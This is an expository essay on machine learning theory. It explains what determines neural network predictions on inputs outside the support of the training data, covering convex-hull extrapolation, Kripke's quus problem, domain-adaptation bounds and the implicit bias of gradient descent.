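# What determines neural network behavior on inputs outside the support of the training data

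## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the support of the training data?

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns an output, which might be a price, a label or a guess at the next word of a text. The simplest kind is the feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron, which consists of layers in sequence. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

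Training starts with random weights and a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, for instance by the average squared difference. Gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the training examples, but the trained network gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. The examples alone do not determine those outputs. They also depend partly on implicit bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to select some of the functions that fit the data over others without any explicit instruction.

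Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes for each token a weighted average of information from other tokens in the sequence. The weights depend on the content of the tokens, so a name can get a large weight when the model processes a pronoun several sentences later. This average ignores order, so designers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. The same learned parameters can process ten tokens or ten thousand, so an input can differ from everything in training by its length alone.

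### Support and extrapolation error

The support of a training distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. More exactly, an input lies outside the support if some small neighborhood around it has probability zero. The neighborhood is needed because every single value of a continuous quantity has probability zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the support to define extrapolation error. Let X be the set of all inputs of interest, D the support of the training distribution, g the true function and f the trained network. For a loss ℓ and a distribution P over the inputs in X but not in D, the extrapolation error is the average of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x drawn from P. This error depends on P as well as on the network, since a network may have a small error just beyond the support and a very large one further out.

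Suppose a network predicts a car's braking distance from its speed, and its training data comes from a test track where speeds ran from 0 to 120 km/h. A new run on the same track at 73.4 km/h is another point from the same distribution. The training data probably doesn't include that exact speed, but it includes many close to it, and ordinary statistical learning theory covers the case.

Now suppose that 2% of the track runs were faster than 100 km/h, and that someone uses the network on a motorway where 80% of the cars go that fast, though none exceeds 120. These inputs are out-of-distribution because the frequencies have changed, but they all lie inside the support. If no speed is more than κ times as probable on the motorway as on the track, the average loss on the motorway is at most κ times the average loss over the track distribution, because each speed's contribution to the average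 grows by at most that factor. Here κ is 40, assuming the speeds within each band (above and below 100 km/h) are distributed the same way in both places. A fortyfold increase is large, but the bound falls toward zero as better training reduces the average loss on the track.

At 180 km/h there is no ceiling, because the track could never have produced such a run and the ratio of probabilities is infinite. Even a perfect record on the track implies nothing about the prediction. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) calls this case out-of-support and calls one type of it out-of-combination. Suppose the network has a second input, whether the road is wet, and the track staff allow wet runs only below 60 km/h. The training data includes wet runs and runs at 100 km/h, but a wet run at 100 km/h is outside the support. Datasets with many features have many such gaps.

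The correct output for an input can change even when the input is well inside the support, which is usually called concept drift. If the car gets new tires, the true braking distance at each speed may change while the speeds themselves stay the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion but becomes slang for something good.

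Leaving the support is also different from moving far from the training distribution. Much of the theory of distribution shift bounds the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds quickly lose their value as the dimension grows. If training inputs fill a cube with side 1 in d dimensions and test inputs fill one with side 1 + δ, the distance grows like δ times the square root of d, so the same small δ gives a distance a hundred times larger in 10,000 dimensions than in one. Their own guarantees depend on the test distribution only through its support, so they hold for any test distribution inside a specified larger box, even one that puts all its probability outside the training cube. These guarantees require a strong assumption about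 the smoothness of the true function, which no amount of training data can verify beyond the cube.

### The rival definition: leaving the convex hull

Many researchers use the word extrapolation to mean prediction on inputs outside the convex hull of the training points, rather than outside the support. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension it is the interval from the lowest point to the highest, and in two it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition, counting predictions inside the hull as interpolation, and argues that networks that handle high-dimensional data are practically always extrapolating.

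A simplified calculation illustrates the claim. If n training points and one new point are drawn from the same continuous distribution, their n + 1 values on any single coordinate are equally likely to come in any order. The new value is therefore the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), the smallest with the same probability, and within the range of the training values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the points have d independent coordinates, the new point falls within the range on all of them with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d. For n = 1,000, this probability is 0.998 when d = 1, about 0.135 when d = 1,000, and about 2 in a billion when d = 10,000. A modest color photograph has more than 10,000 coordinates, although they are far from independent.

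The hull is even smaller than the box formed by the observed ranges, because it lies inside that box and leaves out the corners. At d = 10,000, about 29,000 training points give a new point an even chance of landing in the box. The hull needs far more. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) recounts a 1992 proof by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that, for points spread evenly over a cube, the hull goes from filling almost none of the volume to filling almost all of it at around 2.14^d points, or about 10^33 at d = 100. For points from a ball, the threshold is about d^(d/2), or 10^100 at the same dimension. Almost every new point therefore falls outside the hull of any dataset that anyone could collect, even though it is inside the support by construction.

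For text, the hull definition counts any sentence that does not occur word for word in the training data as extrapolation, even if it differs from a training sentence by one synonym. One standard way to feed a token to a network is as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the token, so a whole text becomes a long list of zeros and ones. A weighted average of such lists can have a zero in some position only if every list in the average has a zero there, and the same holds for ones. The average can therefore be a list of zeros and ones only if all its members are that same list, so the hull of a set of such lists contains no other list of zeros and ones. Brazitikos and Pafis (2026) use this fact in *Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures* to calculate how much of a discrete cube a random sample captures.

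Real images have structure that independent coordinates lack, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new images still tend to fall outside the hull in high dimensions. With MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (photographs), the share of test images inside the hull fell toward zero as they considered more pixels. They also generated data along a single curve, so one number described each point completely, but let the curve wind through many dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. Most test images also fell outside the hull in the internal representation of a trained image network. When they picked 30 of its 512 dimensions at random, the hull contained about 14% of the MNIST test images, 1% of ImageNet's and practically none of CIFAR's.

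*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes up François Chollet's suggestion that what matters is interpolation along the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which natural data lie, which a network learns to flatten. A test image can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still have training images on either side of it along that surface. The paper concludes that the two positions are compatible, since most predictions extrapolate relative to the hull but interpolate along the surface. If so, the hull does not mark the boundary that people cared about.

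*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) provides similar evidence. All the CIFAR-10 test images lay outside the convex hull of the training set, by between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter. Replacing each test image with the nearest point on the hull reduced a trained network's accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The replacement images were blurred and unlike anything in the training set, even though they lay on the edge of the region where networks are supposedly reliable.

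An input can also lie inside the convex hull of the training data but outside the support. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained small networks on two inputs, 0 and 1. The input 0.5 is inside the hull, but the training distribution could never have produced it, and networks that had all learned the two points correctly gave different answers there. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, note that the two definitions are not fully compatible and adopt the one based on support. That definition is better for studying what the data leave undetermined, because it separates new inputs that the training process would eventually have covered from those it never would.

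### The same input under different descriptions

One weakness of support as a concept is that it depends on how the input is represented. Suppose every training photograph shows a cat in the left half of the frame. A photograph with the cat on the right is outside the support when represented as a list of pixels. But for a translation-invariant network, whose output stays the same when the picture shifts, the new photograph is equivalent to a training photograph, so the training data determine the output. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, are approximately translation-invariant. Müller and colleagues therefore treat support as precise only up to the network's invariances, which means the support must also include every input that the architecture cannot distinguish from a member of it.

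Addition is a similar case. Suppose the training data contain only additions of numbers with up to four digits, so a sum of two seven-digit numbers is outside the support. Someone adding column by column needs only two digits and a carry at each step, and all 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations can occur in four-digit sums. The longer sum therefore contains nothing new as a series of column steps, although as a sequence of tokens with positions it contains a seventh digit, which the network has never had to process. Which description is relevant depends on what the network computes, and we can't learn that from the data.

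Netanyahu and colleagues deliberately change the description of an unfamiliar input, rewriting it as a familiar input plus a familiar difference. In the braking example, 180 km/h becomes 110 plus 70. The training data contain runs at 110 and pairs of runs that differ by 70, but never the two together, so an out-of-support problem becomes an out-of-combination problem. This helps only if the true function has a suitable form. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, and (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² is a sum of three products in which each factor involves a alone or b alone. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for missing combinations when the function has this kind of structure and the training data cover enough of the other combinations.

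### Why the support of web text is hard to establish

On the test track, the limits of the support were known in advance, but usually only a sample is available. If a type of input has probability p, the chance that n independent examples all lack it is (1 − p)^n, so an input type that occurs once in a million draws will be missing from about 90% of datasets with 100,000 examples. A missing input type may therefore be rare or impossible, and the network receives the same data in either case. Müller and colleagues found that their transformer's predictions deteriorated as inputs became less probable, well before the probability reached zero, which suggests that in practice predictions worsen gradually toward the edge of the support rather than abruptly at it.

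The support is even harder to define for a language model trained on web text, because nobody has specified the distribution. A crawl of the web happens once, and there is no agreement on what else it could have contained. Researchers instead check whether a test item, or something close to it, occurs in the corpus. Even this is difficult, because a close match may be worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published its corpus, for semantic duplicates, which are items with different wording that pose the same task as a test question or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition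 site CodeForces. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered all the data from the later training stages but only a 1% sample of the pretraining text. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicate pairs.

Because of such overlap, a model that seems to extrapolate may have met the same kind of problem in other words during training. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 items in 10,000 were semantic duplicates. When they fine-tuned models on synthetic duplicates at that rate, accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points even on puzzles that had no duplicate in the training data. In their larger experiments, most of the gains did not carry over to related benchmarks. A search for semantic duplicates can show that an item is effectively inside the training data, but finding none proves little, and outsiders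 cannot search unpublished corpora at all.

Broad pretraining covers more of the inputs that users will later supply, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change. Researchers who want inputs that are clearly outside the support therefore tend to construct them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that is almost free of misspellings because GPT-4 wrote them. It then introduces typos that leave the length of each word unchanged. With larger tokens, a typo would also change how the word is split into tokens, and it would be impossible to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the misspelling.

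## If the data leave the answer open, what can settle it?

Many functions fit the training data equally well but give different answers for an input outside its support. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her previous sums are consistent with this reading, under which she should have answered 5.

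Kripke asked what fact makes it true that she meant addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, replace her past sums with a language model's training data. A network that has seen only sums of numbers below 57 gets zero loss whether it computes addition or quus. Changing the threshold to 58 or 1,000, or the 5 to a 6, gives other functions that fit the training data equally well.

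David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) is a related statistical result. Suppose the inputs are strings of ten bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the training data cover 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings. There are 2^24 ways to label the other 24, so about 16.8 million functions fit the data perfectly. If all of them are equally likely, each missing label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the known labels are. Every learning method then gets half of the unseen strings right on average, including a method that predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

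The theorem worries few practitioners because it assumes that labels have no pattern. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that nothing is learnable under this assumption and that no real problem satisfies it. If similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, the known labels carry information about the missing ones and the theorem no longer applies. But this regularity is local, and they show that a different obstacle remains outside the support even when every candidate function is smooth and simple.

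### Two functions that agree on the training window

If two functions have a root-mean-square difference of at most ε over the training distribution, n noisy training examples may not be enough to tell which function generated them. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to each output, any procedure that uses only these examples guesses correctly with probability at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) for at least one of the two functions, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When √n · ε is much smaller than σ, this bound is barely above one half. The bound applies to choosing between the functions by training loss, held-out loss or cross-validation, since these methods use only data from the training window.

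Their main example pairs sin x with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π, the root-mean-square gap between the two is only 0.0016. With noise of 0.1, a thousand examples would give at most a 60% chance of correctly guessing which function produced them, and a 95% chance would take more than 42,000 examples. But at 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

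Enough data from the window will separate these two functions, but no amount will separate sin x from a function that equals sin x up to π and sin x + (x − π) after it, because the two are identical inside the window. Infinitely many functions match sin x inside the window and differ from it outside, whether or not the data are noisy.

Aguilar and colleagues then trained a network with five hidden layers on noiseless values of the sine between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3% of the sine's average size inside the training interval and 155.9% outside it. They repeated the experiment with an identical network that received the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x, and the error was 0.3% both inside and outside the interval. Since x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, every test input was now equivalent to an input from the training interval.

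This test was easy because one of the two new features is the correct answer. A harder version used the target sin x · cos 2x, with sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as inputs. No weighted sum of these inputs equals the target. Linear regression on them was off by about 82% outside the window, while a network was off by 2.5%.

The network with the raw input made almost the same errors beyond π when its training data came from the polynomial. Its error was about 154% measured against the sine and 100% against the polynomial, compared with 156% and 101% when the data came from the sine. So the true function seems to have had little influence on its predictions there. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the curve as a sine in both cases. Its error was about 9% when the true function was the sine and 99.8% when it was the polynomial.

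Choosing the simplest function that fits can settle the answer only after we choose the terms used to write the function. In powers of x, the polynomial has five terms and the sine has infinitely many, but in periodic features the sine has one. Given sine data and powers of x, SINDy, a method that searches for formulas with few terms, returned a polynomial whose error beyond π exceeded 9,999%. Both powers of x and periodic features fit the data in the window, so the fit doesn't determine which to use.

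The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not explain the noiseless experiment, because exact data distinguish the sine from the polynomial. The network never fitted the data closely enough to benefit from this, since its error inside the window was about as large as the gap between the two functions.

Better validation inside the window helps only partly. In 300 trials with noisy sine data and four candidate sets of features, cross-validation chose the periodic features 81% of the time and polynomials the rest. Validation on a thin strip just beyond the window chose correctly every time, but this required data from outside the original support. In another test, with several periodic inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low had a smaller error than the correct features inside the window, but an error about 30 times larger outside it.

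### Why reweighting and adaptation bounds do not help

Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for data that come from the wrong distribution. If p(x) is the probability of an input in training and q(x) its probability in use, statisticians multiply the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x). The average over the training distribution is then the sum of p(x) · q(x)/p(x) · loss(x), where p(x) cancels and leaves the average loss under q. In the motorway example, each track run faster than 100 km/h gets a weight of 40 and each slower run about 0.2.

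For a car at 180 km/h the formula divides by zero, but no program attempts the division because there are no training data at that speed to weight. If 30% of the cars on another motorway exceed 120 km/h, the weighted average covers only the other 70%, with no warning that anything is missing. This is why some adaptation methods assume from the outset that the test support lies inside the training support, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*.

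Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that does not divide by p(x). It concerns classifiers with two possible labels, chosen from a fixed class H, and it limits the error on a target distribution T in terms of the error on the source distribution S that supplied the training data:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

The term d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that a single classifier in H can achieve.

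*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that d never exceeds the L¹ distance between the two distributions, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the supports are disjoint. The divergence d also reaches 2 if H contains two classifiers that always agree on S and always disagree on T. Even classifiers much less flexible than a neural network can meet this condition. Suppose each classifier predicts a long stopping distance above a single cutoff speed, the training speeds run from 0 to 120 km/h, and the test speeds run from 130 to 200. Cutoffs of 125 and 250 give identical labels throughout training and opposite labels throughout testing, so ½d = 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

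Even if H is restricted enough to keep d small, λ can be large, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) says there is then no way to adapt from the source to the target. Calculating λ requires target labels, so without them a small λ is an assumption. Many methods try to reduce d by training a network to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) traces this approach back to this bound. But similar-looking inputs don't supply the missing labels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. Two target problems can agree on everything in the source data and have opposite labels in the unseen region, so no method that learns only from the source can do well on both. The book describes a more modest approach, in which the learner also examines unlabeled target data and either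 produces an accurate predictor or refuses the task.

### Which assumptions restore a guarantee, and what do they cost?

Any guarantee about a region without data has to rest on an assumption about the true function, such as that it belongs to a known class. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) uses a worst-case transfer coefficient to measure how much larger the error can be in the new region under this assumption. The coefficient is the largest ratio of mean squared error in the new region to mean squared error in the training region, over all possible differences between the true function and the fitted one. If the class contains all functions, the coefficient is infinite, because the two functions can agree throughout the training region and differ by any amount elsewhere. If every function in the class is a weighted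 sum of a fixed list of features, the coefficient is finite under mild conditions and can be calculated without labels.

The coefficient grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the new input is 2. The coefficient is then 13 for straight lines, about 164 for quadratics, 2,187 for cubics and about 409,000 for polynomials of degree five. A mean squared error of 0.01 in training could therefore become 0.13 at the new input for lines, and about 22 for cubics.

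Wei and colleagues tested this approach on five physical systems that change phase, such as a magnet that loses its magnetism when heated. They trained models on data from one phase and used them to predict the other. Polynomial and kernel regression recovered the structure of the unseen phase in all five systems, while neural networks did not, even though an ordinary one had fitted the training phase to numerical precision. However, the ordinary network had the lowest error of any method on the temperature of a fluid heated from below. Physical theory justifies a low-degree polynomial for the magnet, but Wei and colleagues concede that they had no such justification in advance for the other systems.

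Assuming the wrong class of functions can be much worse than assuming a vague one. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues fitted noisy data from x² between 1 and 2. Their average error from 2 to 10 was 3.2% when they assumed a power law and above 9,999% when they assumed an exponential.

#### Smoothness

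Smoothness alone doesn't determine how a function continues outside the training window, since a smooth function can match the sine up to π and then depart from it as gradually as you like. Analyticity, which means that the function equals a convergent power series near every point, is a much stronger constraint, because two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree on the whole line. Knowing such a function exactly on the training window would therefore determine it everywhere, but a finite, noisy sample determines much less.

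Adcock and colleagues describe how far a polynomial can extrapolate when it is fitted to a function of one input, x, between −1 and 1. Extrapolation to the interval from −ω to ω is possible when ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ, where ρ measures how far the function remains analytic when x is allowed to be a complex number. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real number but undefined at the imaginary number i. This gives ρ = 1 + √2, so the limit is ω = √2, or about 1.41, although the curve looks ordinary there.

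Even within the limit, a polynomial fit can amplify errors in the data. As the degree n increases, the approximation error shrinks roughly like (ζ(ω)/ρ)^n, but the possible amplification grows like ζ(ω)^n. For the same function at ω = 1.2 and n = 20, the approximation factor is about 0.006 and the amplification factor is about 250,000. Lower degrees amplify errors less, but the fit improves much more slowly as the data increase.

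The main results of Adcock and colleagues concern functions of many inputs, where most inputs matter little. In one case, every input may range over an interval ω times as wide as in training, and the error still falls as fast as it does inside the training region. The largest permitted ω depends on how rough the function is in each input and on a total smoothness budget. If the budget is seven times the summed roughness and the error falls approximately as 1/m with m examples, their formula gives a limit of 1.25. In another case, the permitted range grows without bound for later inputs, but learning is slower.

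Noise still limits the guaranteed accuracy. In the 1/m case, that accuracy improves only a hundredfold when the errors in the data shrink a thousandfold. The guarantees show that stable extrapolation is possible for specially constructed families of polynomials and networks, though the polynomial version is generally impractical to compute. They don't cover networks trained in the usual way.

#### Symmetry and additivity

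A known symmetry lets one training example determine the answer for all its transformed versions, as with the shifted cat photographs. The periodic features in the sine experiment used such a symmetry. Aguilar and colleagues report a more practical case, in which a network had to recognize tumors in tissue images from different hospitals, each with its own staining colors. On images from a hospital absent from training, the network scored 0.754, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Converting all the images to the same stain colors raised the score to 0.984. A random color transformation of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, so the gain depended on choosing a transformation that removed the irrelevant variation.

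Building in a symmetry that holds only in part can do harm. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Even when the symmetry is correct, the network must still learn a function from the data. In a benchmark with d periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues needed about 4^d examples even with the right features, or more than 65,000 for d = 8.

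Additive structure is useful when the training data vary one input at a time, for example when a laboratory has tested each drug alone but never two together. If the effects add, the effect of a combination is the sum of the separate effects. But it can be hard to know on what scale they add. Suppose a car needs 12 meters to stop at 50 km/h on a dry road, 25 meters at the same speed on a wet road, and 49 meters at 100 km/h on a dry road. Adding the 13 extra meters for the wet surface gives 62 meters at 100 km/h on a wet road, but if water halves the tires' grip, the true distance is about 98 meters. Here the effects add on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the distance always adds the same amount.

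*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) allows some interaction between the inputs. In its model, the output is a sum of separate effects plus nonlinear functions of weighted sums of the inputs, with random noise added to those sums before the nonlinear functions apply. The noise pushes the sums to values that single inputs could not reach, so the spread of the outputs contains information about combinations. This requires assuming that the noise enters in this way and that the interaction part always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. The guarantee covers new combinations only when each input stays within its observed range.

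#### A theorem for unseen combinations

The transductive method of Netanyahu and colleagues, which rewrites a new input x as a familiar anchor x′ plus a familiar difference Δ = x − x′, has an explicit bound. The simplest version is a multiplication table with one missing entry. Each entry is a row factor times a column factor, so if the first row is 2, 6 and the second row is 5, ?, the missing entry must be 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. The calculation fails if the top-left entry is zero, and if that entry is close to zero, small errors in the known entries cause large errors in the missing one.

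In the theorem, differences correspond to rows and anchors to columns. The model's prediction is the inner product of two learned vectors of length p, one computed from the difference Δ and the other from the anchor x′. The theorem has three conditions.

1. Two distributions over differences and two over anchors combine into four blocks. The training pairs cover all the blocks except the last, which combines the second distribution of each kind, and the test pairs fall within the four blocks together. "Cover" means that no event is more than κ times as probable under the covered distribution (or sum of distributions) as under the one that covers it.
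2. The true function is itself an inner product of a vector f(Δ) and a vector g(x′), both of length p, and its absolute value never exceeds M. (For several outputs, this holds for each one.)
3. In the first block, f and g vary in all p directions. Formally, the smallest singular value of the average of f fᵀ, and of the average of g gᵀ, is at least σ² > 0.

If the loss is the squared error and the training error is at most σ²/4κ, then

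test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

With κ = 2 and M = 2σ, the multiplier is 4,100, which is large but finite, so a sufficiently small training error guarantees a small test error on inputs that could never have appeared in training. The first condition describes the available data, and the second is the assumption about the world that makes the extrapolation possible.

In experiments, the method stayed accurate for about one width of the training range beyond its edge. Farther out, the required differences were unlike those in training. The method worked well on periodic functions but much less well on polynomials, even though a quadratic has the required algebraic form. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to push an object to goals on a side of the table not used in training. The average final distance from the goal was 0.02 with the method and 0.258 with a standard network.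 In an easier task, where the arm only had to reach the goal, a plain linear model did as well as the transductive one.

### Is there an answer to the skeptic?

The quus example conflates what the network will output for 68 + 57 with whether that output is right. The weights are fixed after training, so anyone can find the output by running the network. Whether the output is right depends on something outside the network. For braking distances, it depends on how far the car actually travels before it stops. For sums, instructions and most uses of words, it depends on what people mean, which was Kripke's subject.

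One reply to the skeptic that Barman and colleagues consider is that a person who means addition is disposed to answer 125, even if nobody ever asks her. They object that the same problem returns, because we would have to know that she is disposed to add and not to "quadd". This objection is weaker for a network, since we can test its disposition directly on as many sums as we like. But if the network answers 5, that is its disposition, and we would still call the answer wrong. So we can learn what the network outputs by testing its disposition, but we can't use that disposition as our standard of correctness.

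Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners that see an endless series of examples. Such a learner can settle a claim like "all numbers in this sequence are positive" while changing its mind at most once, by assuming the claim is true until a counterexample appears. Similarly, a single sum such as 60 + 60 = 120 rules out the original quus. Barman and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes the terms keep a constant meaning as examples accumulate, which the skeptic disputes. A more practical problem for networks is that the theory assumes any counterexample will eventually appear in the data, whereas one outside the support of the training data never will.

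Kripke's solution was that an answer counts as correct because it survives correction by a community of speakers. I may mean addition by "plus" because other people would object if I said 5. Barman and colleagues accept that shared practice can determine which answer is correct, but note that it does not explain what ability produces the answer. They add that a speaker remains subject to correction, whereas a model under test is scored against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments about particular cases. This seems right. Shared practice can establish that 125 is correct, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to say so, which is the reverse of the problem with appealing to dispositions.

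The remaining reply to the skeptic is that learners have inductive biases that favor addition over quus. Barman and colleagues respond that the origin of these biases also needs explaining. Transformers can in principle carry out any computation, but this doesn't show that they learn to follow rules. In Barman and colleagues' addition experiments, extra structure extended the range of correct sums but didn't guarantee correct answers beyond it. Inductive bias is therefore an incomplete reply, because a bias toward the wrong continuation would fit the training data just as well.

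If several functions fit the training data and training ends with one of them, something besides the fit must have made the difference. Any theory that explains networks mainly by their data has to account for this. A physicist might choose periodic features because she has independent reasons to think that the process repeats. When nobody makes such a choice deliberately, implicit bias still favors some ways of extending the function beyond the data over others, whether or not they suit the task.

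## Which of the functions that fit the data does training select?

Suppose a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the desired output 2. The model fits this example perfectly whenever w₁ = 2, and w₂ can have any value because x₂ is zero.

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the prediction error times the input. The second input is zero in the training data, so gradient descent never changes w₂. Starting from the weights (0, 0), it ends at (2, 0), and the model predicts 2 for the new input (1, 1). Starting from (0, 5), it ends at (2, 5), and the model predicts 7. The training loss is zero in both cases, so longer training would not change either prediction.

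With more inputs and examples, gradient descent on a linear model still only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. It therefore ends at the weights nearest to the starting point among those that fit the data. If it starts from zero, these are the weights with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution.

### Four answers from one training example

Now suppose the training example is the input (1, 2) with the output 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent moves them in the direction of the input and stops at (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so from the same start it changes both weights by the same amount and ends at (5/3, 5/3), provided the steps shrink toward the end. For the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second about 1.67. The first solution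 has the smallest sum of squared weights of any fit, while the second has the smallest largest weight. The difference matters in practice because Adam, a widely used optimizer, reduces to sign descent without its averaging over past steps.

How the weights enter the model also affects which function training selects. Suppose we replace w₁ with u₁² and w₂ with u₂², then train u₁ and u₂ by gradient descent with very small steps. Each u grows at a rate proportional to its own size times its input, so u₂ outgrows u₁ exponentially. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.01, training ends near w = (0.02, 2.49), which predicts about 0.02 at (1, 0). If both start at 1, training ends near w = (1.35, 1.82), which predicts about 1.35 at the same point.

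Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the example with the input (1, 0), the data don't affect w₂, so weight decay gradually removes its starting value of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, w₂ falls to 0.05 after about 4,600 steps. The prediction at (1, 1) eventually settles at 1.98, compared with 7 without weight decay. It is slightly below 2 because the decay also shrinks w₁. More generally, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), training with extremely weak weight decay and unlimited time first minimizes the loss, then minimizes the norm of the weights without increasing the loss.

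In these small models, weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights, but the result still depends on how the model is parameterized. With the input (1, 2), weak decay on w₁ and w₂ leads gradient descent to weights of about (1, 2) from any starting point. The same decay on u₁ and u₂ penalizes u₁² + u₂², which equals w₁ + w₂, so the fit with the smallest penalty has weights (0, 2.5). At the input (1, 0), the first fit predicts about 1 and the second predicts about 0.

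Neural networks are not generally linear in their weights, but the rule about the nearest fit still approximately applies to some of them. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match the output of a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers call this regime "lazy", and the rule approximately applies here because a lazy network is almost linear in its weights.

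### The minimum-degree bias

The minimum-norm rule identifies a set of weights, but we still have to work out what function those weights compute. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* for Boolean inputs, which can only be −1 or +1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of different inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. No input needs to appear twice in a product, because its square is always 1.

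Suppose the true function is x₀ · x₁ and the training data include every combination of ±1 values for x₀ and x₁ except (−1, −1). At least one of the two inputs is then always 1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0, which rearranges to x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1. The right-hand side has degree one instead of two and fits every training example, but at (−1, −1) it gives −3 instead of +1.

The minimum-degree interpolator is the function of lowest degree that fits the data. If several interpolators share that degree, it is the one with the least squared weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. Two different functions can't tie, because their average would also fit the data and have less squared weight.

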